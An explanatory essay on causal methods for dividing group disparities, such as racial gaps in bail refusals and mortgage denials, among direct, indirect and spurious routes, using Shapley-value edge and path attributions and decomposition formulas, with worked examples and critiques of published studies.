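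Choosing the linear form for f doesn't solve the problem, even where it fits exactly, because removing the flow of an edge with no influence still changes the prediction. Suppose judges decide by tossing a fair coin. Every flow into J is then 0.5, so their weighted average is 0.5 whatever the weights are. R→J can therefore receive any edge unfairness from 0 to 1, even though neither group nor employment affects the decision. In the court where half of each group has a job, the linear form still gives R→E a weight of 1, as the previous section explained, whereas the constant function gives it 0.

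One could avoid the extrapolation, using only the table, by swapping the group label instead of setting the flow to 0 and averaging the absolute change in the refusal rate over all defendants. R→J gets 0.10 in the additive version and 0.16 in the interacting one, where a swap changes the rate by 40 points for the 40% of defendants who are unemployed. The edge gets 0 if judges ignore group or toss a coin. Like edge unfairness, this measure has no sign.

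### Using the priority list anyway

An agency that already has such a list can cross off any edge whose unfairness is exactly 0, provided that f fits the table exactly and every combination of values occurs. Under those conditions the edge has no influence, and steps 1 to 3 of the direct proof establish this for each edge separately. A positive entry can't be relied on in the same way, as the example of the judges who toss coins shows.

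Entries close to 0 need more care, because edge unfairness depends on how many people the edge affects. If group 1 made up only 1% of defendants in the interacting version and f at flow 0 returned group 0's rates, the edge unfairness of R→J would be 0.005. Yet judges would still refuse unemployed defendants in group 1 more often than those in group 0, by 40 percentage points. Before ruling out an edge with a low score, the agency should therefore check the largest difference in the table, which the sound limit also uses.

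The order of the remaining edges is not worth following, and when one edge carries most of the gap, using the potentials is worse than not having them. The agency could train f several times from different random starting points. A change in the ranking between runs would be a clear warning, but a stable ranking would prove little, since networks of the same design tend to extrapolate in similar ways. The conditional probability tables used to make the list are more useful than the list itself, because the agency can use them to calculate how far the refusal rate of group 1 would fall if the judges, or the employment rate, changed. In a Markovian model, neither forecast requires f.

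## 2021: sharing the gap among edges by averaging over orders

The agency can switch R→J and R→E in either order, and the edge switched last receives the whole interaction. In 2021 three research groups dealt with this by averaging each edge's share over the orders, using the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together.

### The Shapley value

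The rule starts from the worth of every subset of players, meaning what that subset would earn without the others. Imagine the players joining one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the worth rises on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of these credits over all the orders in which the players could join:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

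Here n is the number of players, v(S) is the worth of subset S, and the sum runs over all subsets that don't contain player i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

In the bail court, the players are the two edges that leave R. The worth of a set of edges is the rise in the refusal rate when those edges carry group 1 and the others still carry group 0. In the interacting version, R→J alone is worth 0.08, R→E alone 0.04, and both together 0.28.

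| Order | Credit to R→J | Credit to R→E |
|---|---|---|
| R→J first | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| R→E first | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| average | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The judges' direct response to group therefore accounts for 57% of the gap and employment for 43%. With 500 defendants in each group, the direct response accounts for 80 of the 140 additional refusals in group 1, and employment for 60. Moving from group 1 to group 0 gives the same contributions with the opposite sign, so nobody has to choose a benchmark group.

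Only the Shapley value has all of the following properties:

- The credits sum to the worth of the whole group.
- Players who contribute equally to every subset receive equal credit.
- A player who never changes anything receives nothing.
- If two games are added together, so are the credits.

These properties explain why R→J gets 0.16. The court example is the sum of three games. The first has value 0.08 once R→J switches, the second has value 0.04 once R→E switches, and the third has value 0.16 only if both switch. The first two values go entirely to the edges that produce them. In the third game, neither edge has any effect alone, so the two are interchangeable and get 0.08 each. Averaging over orders therefore splits the interaction equally between the edges.

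### Messages along the edges

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) aims to explain why a machine learning model's output for one person, the foreground, differs from its output for a reference person, the background. Lundberg had helped develop SHAP, a widely used method that treats the model's inputs as players. When the inputs influence one another, the credit each one gets depends on how one varies them. Suppose a model uses the season, rain, a sprinkler and wetness to predict whether a pavement is slippery, but responds directly only to the sprinkler and wetness. The season gets no credit if each input varies independently, but all of it if the other inputs follow the season as they do in reality.

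Both answers are correct, depending on where you draw the line between data and model. Wang and colleagues therefore use a movable boundary through the graph, with the sources on the data side and the output on the model side. In the bail graph, the boundary can lie just after R, where R→J and R→E cross it, or after R and E, where R→J and E→J cross it. Wang and colleagues require that the credits of the edges crossing any boundary sum to the total, and that an edge receive the same credit at every boundary it crosses. Their other two axioms are edge versions of the last two of Shapley's properties.

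These requirements settle the problem of edges in series. R→J carries 0.16 at either boundary, so E→J must carry 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12, the same as R→E. In general, what flows into a variable between the source and the outcome equals what flows out of it. If the agency added schooling between group and employment, all three edges on the longer path would carry 0.12. The gap is the sum over only the edges that cross a single boundary, so the 0.12 counts once however long the path is. The 0.12 on E→J covers only the part of the gap that passes through employment, so it doesn't measure how much weight judges give employment.

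In the algorithm, each edge delivers the current value of its cause to the variable at its end, which uses the cause's background value until then. The algorithm starts at the source, picks an order for the outgoing edges, and follows the first one all the way to the outcome before starting on the next. It credits any change in the outcome to every edge on the path just followed, and averages these credits over all orders. Because the algorithm finishes each path before starting another, the credits don't depend on the boundary.

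Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In linear models, it recovered every direct and indirect effect without error, while each of the three alternatives got the direct effects, the indirect effects or both wrong. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because order doesn't matter in a linear model.

The second dataset came from a United States health survey, with 18 measurements of 9,932 people used to predict survival. For one white person compared with a Black reference person, the direct influence of race lowered the predicted risk by 0.06 on a logarithmic scale. Including its influence through blood pressure, magnesium and blood protein increased the reduction to 0.24. The third dataset had 32,561 census records, used to predict high income. On average over 1,000 people, age and sex influenced the prediction in one direction directly and in the opposite direction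 indirectly, which a single credit per variable would hide. Wang and colleagues drew the causal graphs themselves and describe them as oversimplified.

### The recursive version

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021) derived a similar method in a different way in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, extended it to models with noise and compared it with older causal measures. Their recursive Shapley value defines a separate game at each variable. The players are the edges that leave the variable, and the worth of a set of edges is the credit the variable would have received from upstream if only those edges had worked.

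At R, the game is the one in the table above. At E, the only player is E→J. Without it, R→E would carry nothing, so E→J receives the full 0.12. The method's four axioms are conservation of flow and counterparts of Shapley's other three properties. Singal and Michailidis prove that no other method satisfies all four.

The method can handle several attributes that change at once by adding an artificial starting node with an edge to each of them. The example uses invented equations, but its graph resembles ones learned from the Adult census data. Race and sex influence income directly and also through schooling, marital status and working hours. Changing both raises the probability of a high income from 0.46 to 0.89. The method attributes 0.20 of this 0.43 difference to the direct edge from race and 0.19 to the direct edge from sex. The path-specific effects in the same model sum to 0.54 rather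 than 0.43.

Calculating the shares exactly can take a lot of computation. For k edges leaving one attribute, an agency needs the outcome for 2ᵏ settings. Ten edges give 1,024 settings, which is manageable if the agency has the tables. But the recursion considers edges throughout the graph, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with their number. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the graph only in linear models, because their shares equal products of path coefficients.

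Singal and Michailidis therefore sample orders at random. On a graph with three layers of seven variables and roughly 100 edges, estimating one edge's share took about 10 seconds with 100 samples and 90 seconds with 900. With five layers, 900 samples took about seven hours, although the calculation can be spread over many processors. Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 orders.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) introduces DAG-SHAP, which averages an edge's contribution over the orders that respect causal precedence among the edges. A variable's credit is the sum of the credits of its outgoing edges. DAG-SHAP intervenes on edges, whereas two earlier causal variants of the Shapley value intervene on nodes.

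### Dividing a disparity among paths

*Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to gaps between groups, with whole paths as players. Its method, FACTS, first lists every path that can make a model's prediction depend on the sensitive attribute, including paths on which the attribute is not a cause, such as when an earlier variable influences both the attribute and the prediction. If the data leave the direction of an arrow open and the order of neighbouring variables along the paths is unclear, the method merges those variables into one.

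It then calculates a prediction for each person and each set of paths. It uses the person's real group along the paths in the set and a randomly drawn group along the others, and holds fixed everything about the person that group membership doesn't explain. The Shapley value turns these predictions into a credit for each path, and a path's contribution to the gap is the difference between the two groups' average credits for it. For the interacting version, this again gives 0.16 and 0.12, whatever the relative sizes of the groups.

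| Data | Predicted outcome | Largest contribution | Next largest | Largest opposing contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 48,842 people | high income, men compared with women | marital status, 0.116 | working hours, 0.024 | marital status through family relationship, −0.031 |
| COMPAS, 6,172 people | no reoffending within two years, white compared with non-white people | age, 0.109 | prior crimes, 0.066 | age through prior crimes, −0.017 |
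| Nutrition, 14,704 people | survival for 15 years, white compared with non-white people | poverty and food aid, 0.032 | blood pressure, 0.013 | blood cell counts, −0.008 |

Pan and colleagues trained the prediction models themselves, so the COMPAS row does not describe the commercial software. The figures are now of historical interest, but two of them show how much depends on interpretation. Marital status dominates the results for the Adult data, as it did in the 2017 study that listed it as a redlining attribute. In the COMPAS data, the largest contribution runs from race through age. Race does not cause age, so this path reflects an age difference between the racial groups of defendants in the data.

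The contributions should sum exactly to the gap, but fitted regressions and random sampling left a discrepancy of 6% to 15% of the gap on the Adult and COMPAS data. For path-specific effects, the discrepancy was 23% to 66%.

Pan and colleagues also divide the model's accuracy among the paths, which lets them remove the paths that add much disparity and little accuracy. A parameter λ sets how heavily the procedure penalises disparity. In the Nutrition data, the procedure keeps every path when λ is 0 and none when λ is 1. At 0.1, it keeps only the path through poverty and food aid, which favours white people, and the path through blood cell counts, which disadvantages them. Pan and colleagues find it odd that the procedure keeps two opposing paths because they partly cancel, and attribute this to measuring disparity with a single number. On the COMPAS and Nutrition data, the procedure traded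 accuracy for fairness better than the two established methods they tested. On Adult, removing the one dominant path reduced both disparity and accuracy.

### What a share forecasts

The shares in the bail court sum to 0.28 because the rule is defined so that they always sum to the gap. The rule from the first section, which divides the gap equally among the edges, would also give shares that sum to 0.28, with 0.14 for each edge. So the sum is no evidence that an edge's share predicts what happens when somebody changes that edge.

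The share of 0.16 for R→J corresponds to 80 refusals. This is the average of the 120 refusals that equal treatment by the judges would prevent on its own and the 40 it would prevent after a jobs programme, so it is the wrong forecast in both situations.

The share does predict the effect of showing judges random group labels, but only because the groups are the same size. If group 1 made up 10% of defendants, random labels would reduce the gap by 0.224, but the share would still be 0.16. Pan and colleagues choose which paths to remove by adding up shares, then replace those paths with random draws of this kind, so their procedure can misjudge how much disparity the removal will eliminate.

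Interaction can also make an edge's share larger than the drop in the gap from deleting that edge. In Singal and Michailidis's race and sex example, the direct edge from race has a share of 20 points, but deleting it lowers the gap by only about 14.5. Deleting the edge from sex also lowers the gap by less than its share of 19 points. Together the two edges push the probability of a high income close to its maximum, and either edge alone has much of that effect. Deleting both lowers the gap by 38 points, close to the sum of their shares. An agency therefore can't correct shares by always adjusting them in the same direction.

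Ranking edges by their shares gives the same order as ranking them by how much removing each one alone would reduce the gap when there are two edges, but not always when there are three. Suppose judges' direct response to group adds 6 points to a 16-point gap in all circumstances. The other 10 points arise only among defendants who have neither a job nor a fixed address, and group affects both. The judges' edge gets the largest share, 6 points, and the edges to employment and housing get 5 each. But removing either the employment edge or the housing edge alone would eliminate 10 points. An agency that could fund only one remedy and chose it by share would therefore eliminate 6 points instead of 10.

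An edge with a share of zero isn't necessarily harmless either. In the flipping world of the earlier district example, L→J raises refusals by 0.8 if it switches first and lowers them by 0.8 if it switches last, so its share is 0.

Court records also cannot always determine a share. Suppose there are three districts and three kinds of job, both numbered 1 to 3, with 1 following 3. Each group is spread evenly across the districts. Nine in ten residents have the job with their district's number, and the rest are split evenly between the other two jobs. Judges refuse bail when the district's number is the next one after the job's. If group never affects where people live, L→J has a share of 0. If everyone would live in the next district as a member of group 1, L→J has a share of 0.425 and L→E has a share of −0.425. Both cases produce the same records and the same results in every experiment that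 sets R, L or E. Singal and Michailidis avoid this problem by assuming that the whole causal model is known, and they leave the effects of estimation errors and hidden common causes to later research.

### Dependence on the baseline and the graph

Explanations of individual cases depend on the choice of baseline. In an example from Singal and Michailidis, two voters choose candidate 1, who wins, and a third chooses candidate 2. If all three are undecided in the baseline, the first two voters get credits of 2/3 each and the third gets −1/3. If the third voter has already settled on candidate 2 in the baseline, the same votes give credits of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Wang and colleagues average over many reference people when no single person is a natural baseline, but someone still has to choose the population.

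The shares also depend on how finely the graph divides the routes. Suppose judges learn a defendant's group from a name and a photograph, and the graph replaces R→J with a route through each. If judges apply the harsher treatment only when both point to group 1, the share of R→E drops from 0.12 to 0.093. If either is enough, it rises to 0.147. In both cases, employment and the judges' treatment of each group are the same as before. Adding a variable for the case file, through which both the name and the photograph pass, brings the share back to 0.12, because R then has two outgoing edges again.

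Janzing and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own use of Shapley values to measure intrinsic contributions. They average over combinations of background conditions, and leaving an intermediate variable out of the graph removes some of these combinations, which can change the other variables' shares. They conclude that several notions of causal influence coexist for good reasons, and that the choice among them depends on the intervention one has in mind.

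### Apportioning blame

Singal and Michailidis, who defend the axioms, have a different purpose from the agency's. Their method is meant to assign responsibility for something that has already happened, not to predict what an intervention would achieve. In one of their examples, 100 fishermen share a lake where the fish die out if at least ten people overfish, and all 100 do. No single fisherman made a difference, so a measure based on changing one person's behaviour would assign no responsibility to anyone. The Shapley value assigns each of them 1/100. A court that divides damages among several parties needs shares like these, which add up to exactly the whole harm.

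They also value attributions that stay the same when the same events are modeled differently. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and hers arrives first, but either throw alone would have broken it. An older measure, the degree of responsibility, gives each of them 1/2 in a simple model. In a more detailed model, where Suzy's hit prevents Billy's, his responsibility falls to 0 and hers stays at 1/2. The recursive Shapley value gives each of them 1/2 in both models. If Suzy had thrown before Billy, however, one could model the throws as two successive changes, and she would receive all the credit, because there is no reason to average over orders when the order is known.

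Singal and Michailidis accept that other sets of axioms may be reasonable. In the bail court, the axiom most open to dispute is symmetry, which splits the 80 refusals that need both causes equally, 40 to the judges and 40 to unequal employment. Someone who holds that judges must treat unemployed defendants alike, whatever the state of the job market, would attribute all 80 to the judges, for a total of 120 of the 140 additional refusals. Someone who blames whoever kept group 1 out of work could instead attribute all 80 to employment, for a total of 100.

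## 2018 to 2026: direct, indirect and spurious parts of an observed gap

The shares in the previous section divide the total effect of group membership. An observed gap can also contain a spurious part when group and decision have a common cause, as in the Broward County data. No edge leaving R carries this part, and neither of the agency's remedies would remove it.

Age can act like such a common cause, since migration or birth rates may link it to race. In the interacting version of the bail example, suppose 20% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 are under 25. Judges refuse defendants under 25 ten points more often, whatever their group or employment, and employment does not depend on age. Judges then refuse 24% of group 0 and 56% of group 1, a gap of 32 points. The total effect of group is still 28 points. The other 4 points arise because the share of defendants under 25, who are refused 10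 points more often, is 40 points higher in group 1. If judges treated everyone as group 0 and both groups had group 0's employment rate, they would still refuse 28% of group 1 and 24% of group 0.

### The causal explanation formula

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, derived a formula that splits an observed gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. (This is Junzhe Zhang, not the Zhang of the 2017 work on direct and indirect discrimination.) In their motivating example, a rejected believer sues a company that hires every applicant with a high level of education and nobody else. Education also makes people less religious. In a simulation of 5,000 applicants, the gap between believers and non-believers is 100 points, but the total effect and the natural direct and indirect effects are all close to zero, so the whole gap is spurious.

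The example is more extreme than it needs to be. A gap of exactly 100 points means every non-believer is educated and no believer is. The same records would also fit a company that ignored education and hired only non-believers, so the expert witness could not clear the company without knowing its hiring rule.

The formula uses nested counterfactuals. As before, J(a, E(b)) is the decision on someone whom judges treat as a member of group a and who has the employment they would have had in group b. For people who actually belong to group r, the effects of moving from group a to group b are

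DE(a→b | r) = P(J(b, E(a)) = 1 | R=r) − P(J(a, E(a)) = 1 | R=r)

IE(a→b | r) = P(J(a, E(b)) = 1 | R=r) − P(J(a, E(a)) = 1 | R=r)

SE(a→b) = P(J(a, E(a)) = 1 | R=b) − P(J(a, E(a)) = 1 | R=a)

DE and IE compare the same people in two settings. SE compares the members of the two groups in one setting, so it captures whatever already differs between them. The causal explanation formula has two forms:

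gap = DE(0→1 | 0) − IE(1→0 | 0) − SE(1→0)

gap = SE(0→1) + IE(0→1 | 1) − DE(1→0 | 1)

The minus signs appear because some effects run backwards, from group 1 to group 0. Each form is easier to read as three steps from group 0's refusal rate to group 1's. The upper form changes the judges' treatment, then employment, then the people (in this court, their ages). The lower form makes the same changes in reverse order.

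The table shows both walks in two courts. In the court described above, judges treat youth the same way in both groups. In the other court, judges consider age only in group 1, where they refuse young defendants 20 points more often than older ones.

| Part | Youth counts in both groups, judges change first | Youth counts in both groups, age changes first | Youth counts only in group 1, judges change first | Youth counts only in group 1, age changes first |
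|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| indirect | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| spurious | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 |
| observed gap | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The direct and indirect parts depend on the order of the changes because, as the section on natural effects explains, the interaction goes to whichever changes last. If youth counts only in group 1, the spurious part also depends on the order. Giving group 0 the ages of group 1 then changes nothing while judges treat everyone as group 0, but adds 8 points once they treat everyone as group 1. The three parts can change in six orders, and the formula uses two of them. In a linear model, all six orders give the same parts.

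If the records include every common cause, all these parts follow from the tables. For the spurious part, with z standing for age,

SE(0→1) = Σ P(J=1 | R=0, e, z) · P(e | R=0, z) · [P(z | R=1) − P(z | R=0)]

where the sum runs over the values of employment and age. In the court where youth counts in both groups, this gives 0.10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.04.

The direct, indirect or spurious part of a gap is zero if the graph has no route of that kind, so a nonzero part is evidence that the route exists. The overall gap is much less informative because its parts can cancel. In another simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, a direct and an indirect effect, each about 0.8 in size, nearly cancelled and left a gap of 0.009.

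### Using the formula to choose a policy

Zhang and Bareinboim also use the formula to forecast what happens when a policy disables one of the routes. They delete that route's term and add up the rest. In an example with a gap of 0.352, the spurious part is 0.231, the direct part 0.075 and the indirect part 0.046, so they recommend acting on the spurious route. (One equation in the paper swaps the spurious and indirect figures, but the forecasts match the values given here.)

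Deleting a term gives the right forecast only for some policies. In the bail court where youth counts in both groups, with the walk in which age changes first, deleting the direct part of 0.24 leaves 0.08, which is the gap if judges treated everyone as group 0. Deleting the indirect part of 0.04 leaves 0.28, which is the gap if group 0's employment fell to group 1's level, a change no agency would want. A jobs programme that raised group 1's employment to group 0's level would leave a gap of only 0.12.

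United States courts require affirmative action to be "narrowly tailored". Zhang and Bareinboim propose a numerical version of this requirement, in which decision-makers may favour the disadvantaged group by no more than the sum of the indirect and spurious parts. In the bail court the limit is 0.04 + 0.04, so judges could refuse group 1 up to 8 percentage points less often than otherwise similar members of group 0. Any more would leave group 0 with the higher refusal rate. This limit allows compensation for the spurious part, which anyone who considers age a fair reason to refuse bail would oppose.

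"Spurious" therefore means only that the influence does not start at the sensitive attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the three parts to two doctrines of discrimination law. Disparate treatment concerns the direct part. Disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination, can cover the indirect and spurious parts unless the employer or court can justify the variables involved as necessary. In the hiring example, the company's defence depends on whether the job requires education.

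### Parts for subgroups and individuals

Both the formula and the later framework of Plečko and Bareinboim rest on what they call the standard fairness model. It sorts the recorded variables into confounders, which are common causes of attribute and outcome, and mediators. The analyst needn't draw the arrows within either set, but has to assume that no hidden causes link the sets to each other, to the attribute or to the outcome. Because the model groups the mediators together, the indirect part combines all the edges from R to the mediators, while the direct part corresponds to the single edge R→J.

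Plečko and Bareinboim then classify measures of discrimination by the route an influence takes and by the people over whom one averages it. The choice of people matters whenever an effect differs between them. In the court where youth counts only in group 1, changing the judges' treatment from group 0's to group 1's, while keeping employment as in group 0, has the following effects.

| People over whom one averages | Direct effect |
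|---|---|
| all defendants | 0.16 |
| members of group 0 | 0.12 |
| members of group 1 | 0.20 |
| defendants aged 25 or over | 0.08 |
| defendants under 25 | 0.28 |

All five numbers are correct, but they measure different things. For an agency writing guidelines, the last two are probably the most useful, because they show where the judges' treatment differs most. An average effect can also be zero when the effect helps some people and harms others.

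*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Fariha and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such subgroups. In one survey, men were less likely than other people to feel nervous often (37% against 45%), but among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctors had advised exercise, men were more likely to (47% against 43%). The program looks for a few large subgroups with little overlap, and for factors that affect the two groups being compared differently within those subgroups. It doesn't divide the gap among causal paths.

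Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, notes that records aren't enough to compute the interaction between direct and indirect effects for a population as narrow as people who share the same group, age and employment, or for a single person. Computing it would require knowing what employment the same person would have had in each group.

### Several mediators, several confounders

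An agency may want to know which mediators account for the indirect part of a gap. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method of Plečko and Bareinboim that orders the mediators so that causes come before their effects, then switches them from group 0 to group 1 one at a time. Each mediator's share is the change in the outcome when it is switched.

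If no mediator influences another, the mediators can be changed in any order. Suppose judges refuse defendants 50 percentage points more often if they have neither a job nor a fixed address, and that each of these problems affects 20% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, independently. The proportion with both problems rises from 4% to 36%, so the indirect part is 16 points. If employment changes first, it accounts for 4 points and housing for 12. If housing changes first, it accounts for 4 and employment for 12.

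Berarducci and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of one another given the attribute and the confounders. The mediators in this example are independent, but the judges' rule isn't linear, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Their formula for a mediator's share also doesn't match their definition of it when one mediator influences another. In the district example from the section on identification, district influences employment, and judges look at both. The definition makes district's share the effect of giving a defendant the district they would live in as a member of group 1, while keeping employment as it would be in group 0. District is a recanting witness here, so no records can determine this effect, which is 0 in the constant world and 0.8 in the flipping world. The formula gives 0 in both because it lets employment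 adjust to the new district. It calculates the contribution of each edge from R to a mediator, including everything further downstream. That is a sensible quantity, and the data identify it in a Markovian model.

For the spurious part, the method adjusts for one more confounder at each step. It compares the two groups among people with the same values of the confounders added so far, averages over the population, and credits the new confounder with the resulting fall in the gap. If two confounders carry the same information, the first one added gets all the credit. Berarducci and colleagues point out that their theorem has no counterpart for confounders, because each step depends on the earlier ones.

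Saarela and Karvanen describe recent work that averages over all the orders the graph allows, and propose instead combining variables that sit side by side in the graph and have a similar role. Employment and housing would then have a joint share of 16 points, including their interaction, and nobody would have to decide which problem to blame for defendants who have both. This is the better choice when one remedy would address both problems. It doesn't help an agency that has to choose between jobs and housing, because forecasts of the separate changes are more useful for that choice than any share.

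### Testing whether the parts interact

If the parts did not interact, the order would not matter. Plečko therefore proposes testing for interactions before choosing a decomposition. He writes the gap as a sum in which every effect runs from group 0 to group 1 and the interactions have their own terms:

gap = direct + indirect + direct–indirect interaction + spurious + total–spurious interaction

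In the court where youth counts only in group 1, this is 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0 + 0.08 = 0.40.

Each test has the null hypothesis that one interaction is zero. The total–spurious interaction is zero if a change from group 0 to group 1 would have the same average effect on members of both groups. In this court, that change would raise refusals by 0.32 in group 0 and by 0.40 in group 1, a difference of 0.08. The direct–indirect interaction is zero if the judges' response to group is the same whether defendants have group 0's or group 1's employment. For group 0, the response is 0.12 with its own employment and 0.28 with group 1's, a difference of 0.16.

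The procedure estimates each interaction with a 95% confidence interval. It predicts each person's outcome with machine learning models trained on other people's data, then corrects for the models' bias. If a test rejects the hypothesis that an interaction is zero, the interaction stays in the decomposition as a separate term. Otherwise the analyst drops it and reports a simpler sum.

A finer version splits the total–spurious interaction into direct–spurious, indirect–spurious and three-way terms. In this court the whole 0.08 is direct–spurious. This interaction can appear even if judges ignore age. If young people were more often unemployed, and judges treated the groups differently only among the unemployed, the average difference in treatment would still be larger among the young.

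Plečko proves that if an estimated interaction really differs from zero, the underlying mechanisms interact. Mechanisms can also interact when the average interaction is zero. In one of his examples, the direct–indirect interaction is 1 for half of the people and −1 for the other half. Testing each half separately would reveal the interaction.

His tests concern interaction between routes, which can be absent even when a rule combines two causes. In the earlier court example, half of each group has a job, and judges treat the groups differently only among the unemployed. Because group does not affect employment, there is no indirect route, so the interaction is zero and the order in which the edges change doesn't matter.

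In simulations with 500 to 8,000 records, the tests raised false alarms at about the intended rate. They detected more of the real interactions in larger samples but missed some even with 8,000 records. Plečko then ran five tests on each of ten datasets with 2,111 to 48,842 records. Of the 50 interactions, 10 were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce two or three. Three remained significant after he corrected for the number of tests.

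Only four of the ten datasets have race or sex as the attribute of interest. Two of these, on COMPAS scores and credit card defaults in Taiwan, had no significant interactions. The other two, on the 2018 United States census and a set of intensive care records, each had two significant interactions before the correction.

Plečko concludes that simpler decompositions may often be possible. That is plausible, but a test may miss an interaction because there are too few records. With 1,000 defendants, the interaction of 0.16 in the bail court has a standard error of about 0.03, so the test would almost certainly detect it. The test would miss an interaction of 0.04 more often than not, and an analyst who then dropped the term would report parts that don't quite sum to the gap. An agency is better off keeping the estimate and its confidence interval, whatever the test result.

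### An automated analysis of the Adult data

Berarducci and colleagues built a program, FairMind, that carries out the whole analysis. The user names the outcome, the sensitive attribute, the mediators and the confounders. The program estimates the tables, calculates the parts, and passes the numbers to a language model that writes a report.

Their main example uses the Adult census data, with the probability of a low income as the outcome. The confounders are relationship (a person's position in the household) and native country, and the mediators are working hours and occupation. The table gives each part of the gap, and positive numbers mean a disadvantage for women.

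| Part of the gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| spurious, relationship | 16.85 |
| spurious, native country | −0.02 |
| indirect, occupation | 0.77 |
| indirect, hours worked | 0.27 |
| direct | −0.51 |
| observed gap | 17.36 |

About 97% of the gap is therefore spurious, and nearly all of that is attributed to the relationship variable. Berarducci and colleagues describe occupation's effect as about twice that of hours, although by their figures it is nearly three times as large. They conclude that the data show no substantial discrimination, since the total effect of sex is only half a percentage point.

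That conclusion depends on treating relationship as a confounder, meaning that it influences a person's sex or shares a cause with it. But its categories include "husband" and "wife", which partly record a person's sex. Relationship would make more sense as a mediator, which would make the 16.85 points part of the indirect effect of sex. The same paper treats relationship as a mediator in its analysis of race. In 2017, Zhang, Wu and Wu had attributed almost the same amount, 17.5 points, to indirect discrimination through marital status. Both analyses attribute most of the gap to family circumstances, and this part is classed as discrimination in one and as spurious in the other only because of the assumed direction of an arrow.

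Another example in the paper uses the same data and outcome, but with education as the only confounder and hours as the only mediator. About 16 points of the roughly 19-point gap are then direct, whereas the gap is almost entirely spurious with the other choice of variables.

The observed gap between men and women shouldn't depend on which other variables the analyst selects, but it shrank by 1.6 points, probably because of smoothing. FairMind adds an imaginary record for each possible value in every row of its tables, to avoid estimating probabilities from no data. With more variables, more combinations are nearly empty. There are hardly any female husbands, for example, so the imaginary records largely determine their estimated incomes. If smoothing explains the change in the gap, its influence was three times as large as the total effect of sex that FairMind reported.

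When the attribute has more than two values, the program averages the effects over pairs of groups, and this average can also mislead. For race, the average total effect was 0.006, but the effects for individual pairs ranged from −0.126 to 0.095.

Berarducci and colleagues did not check the written reports systematically, but they show one comparison on 395 school records. A language model working directly from the raw data miscalculated the total effect and misjudged the role of study time, while the one given FairMind's numbers made neither error. The instructions forbid the model to invent figures and require it to state whether the gap is mainly direct, indirect or spurious. This may well prevent arithmetic errors. But the model receives only the results and the roles the user assigned to the variables, so a report on the Adult data could correctly describe the gap as mostly spurious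 and still mislead readers about discrimination.

### Splitting variance instead of a gap

The variance decomposition of Saarela and Karvanen assigns to each variable the variance it explains beyond the earlier variables. It suits comparisons of many groups, such as hospitals, where there is no single gap to divide. The table shows this decomposition for the bail court where youth matters in both groups.

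| Order | Age | Group | Employment | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age, group, employment | 4.7% | 6.8% | 12.8% | 75.7% |
| group, age, employment | 0.8% | 10.7% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Most of the variance remains unexplained, because defendants with the same age, group and employment still receive different decisions. Like arrow strengths, these percentages have no sign and are small when the minority group is small, however badly judges treat its members.

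Saarela and Karvanen show how to check separately whether each variable's percentage has a causal meaning. It does when the variables earlier in the order are enough to remove any spurious association between that variable and the outcome. In the upper row, group's 6.8% has a causal meaning because age comes before group. In the lower row, group's 10.7% does not, since it includes the spurious part of the gap. Age's 4.7% has a causal meaning only if age influences group membership. If the two are associated only through some earlier cause, the 4.7% also includes some of the effect of group.

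The check applies to one variable at a time, so a hidden common cause does not always invalidate the whole decomposition. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an unrecorded illness causes some defendants to lose their jobs and also leads judges to refuse them bail. In the original bail graph, where group comes first and employment second, group's percentage would still have a causal meaning, but employment's would not. If employment came first, neither percentage would have one, because of "explaining away".

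## 2022 to 2026: mortgage decisions, and what a wrong graph does to the shares

The United States publishes records of individual mortgage decisions, so researchers can try these methods on real lending cases. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) divides a racial gap in mortgage denials among a direct route and one route for each of four financial variables.

The data cover 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of the 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5% of the 82,721 white ones. Black applicants had lower average incomes ($143,600 against $204,500) and owed more relative to their incomes (39.1% against 36.2%). They also applied to borrow a larger share of the home's value (86.7% against 79.0%).

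The graph has the same shape as the bail graph, with race as the sensitive attribute and denial as the decision. The mediators are the debt-to-income ratio, credit score, income and the loan-to-value ratio. The neighbourhood's median income and share of minority residents precede race in the graph. The graph also includes unrecorded causes, such as inherited wealth, that influence both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision.

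Natural effects cannot be identified from the data because of those hidden causes, so Rajamanickam estimated interventional effects, which are defined by drawing each applicant's finances at random from one group's distribution. The estimator fits a model of denial given race, finances and neighbourhood. It takes the difference between the model's predictions for Black and white applicants, averages it over the finances of white applicants, and then uses the model's errors to correct the result. Rajamanickam used a random sample of 30,000 applications and made each prediction with a model trained on other parts of the sample.

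| Route from race to denial | Percentage points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 1.9 | 23.4% |
| debt-to-income ratio | 2.4 | 30.5% |
| credit score | 1.6 | 20.2% |
| income | 1.4 | 17.7% |
| loan-to-value ratio | 0.7 | 8.3% |
| total | 7.9 | 100% |

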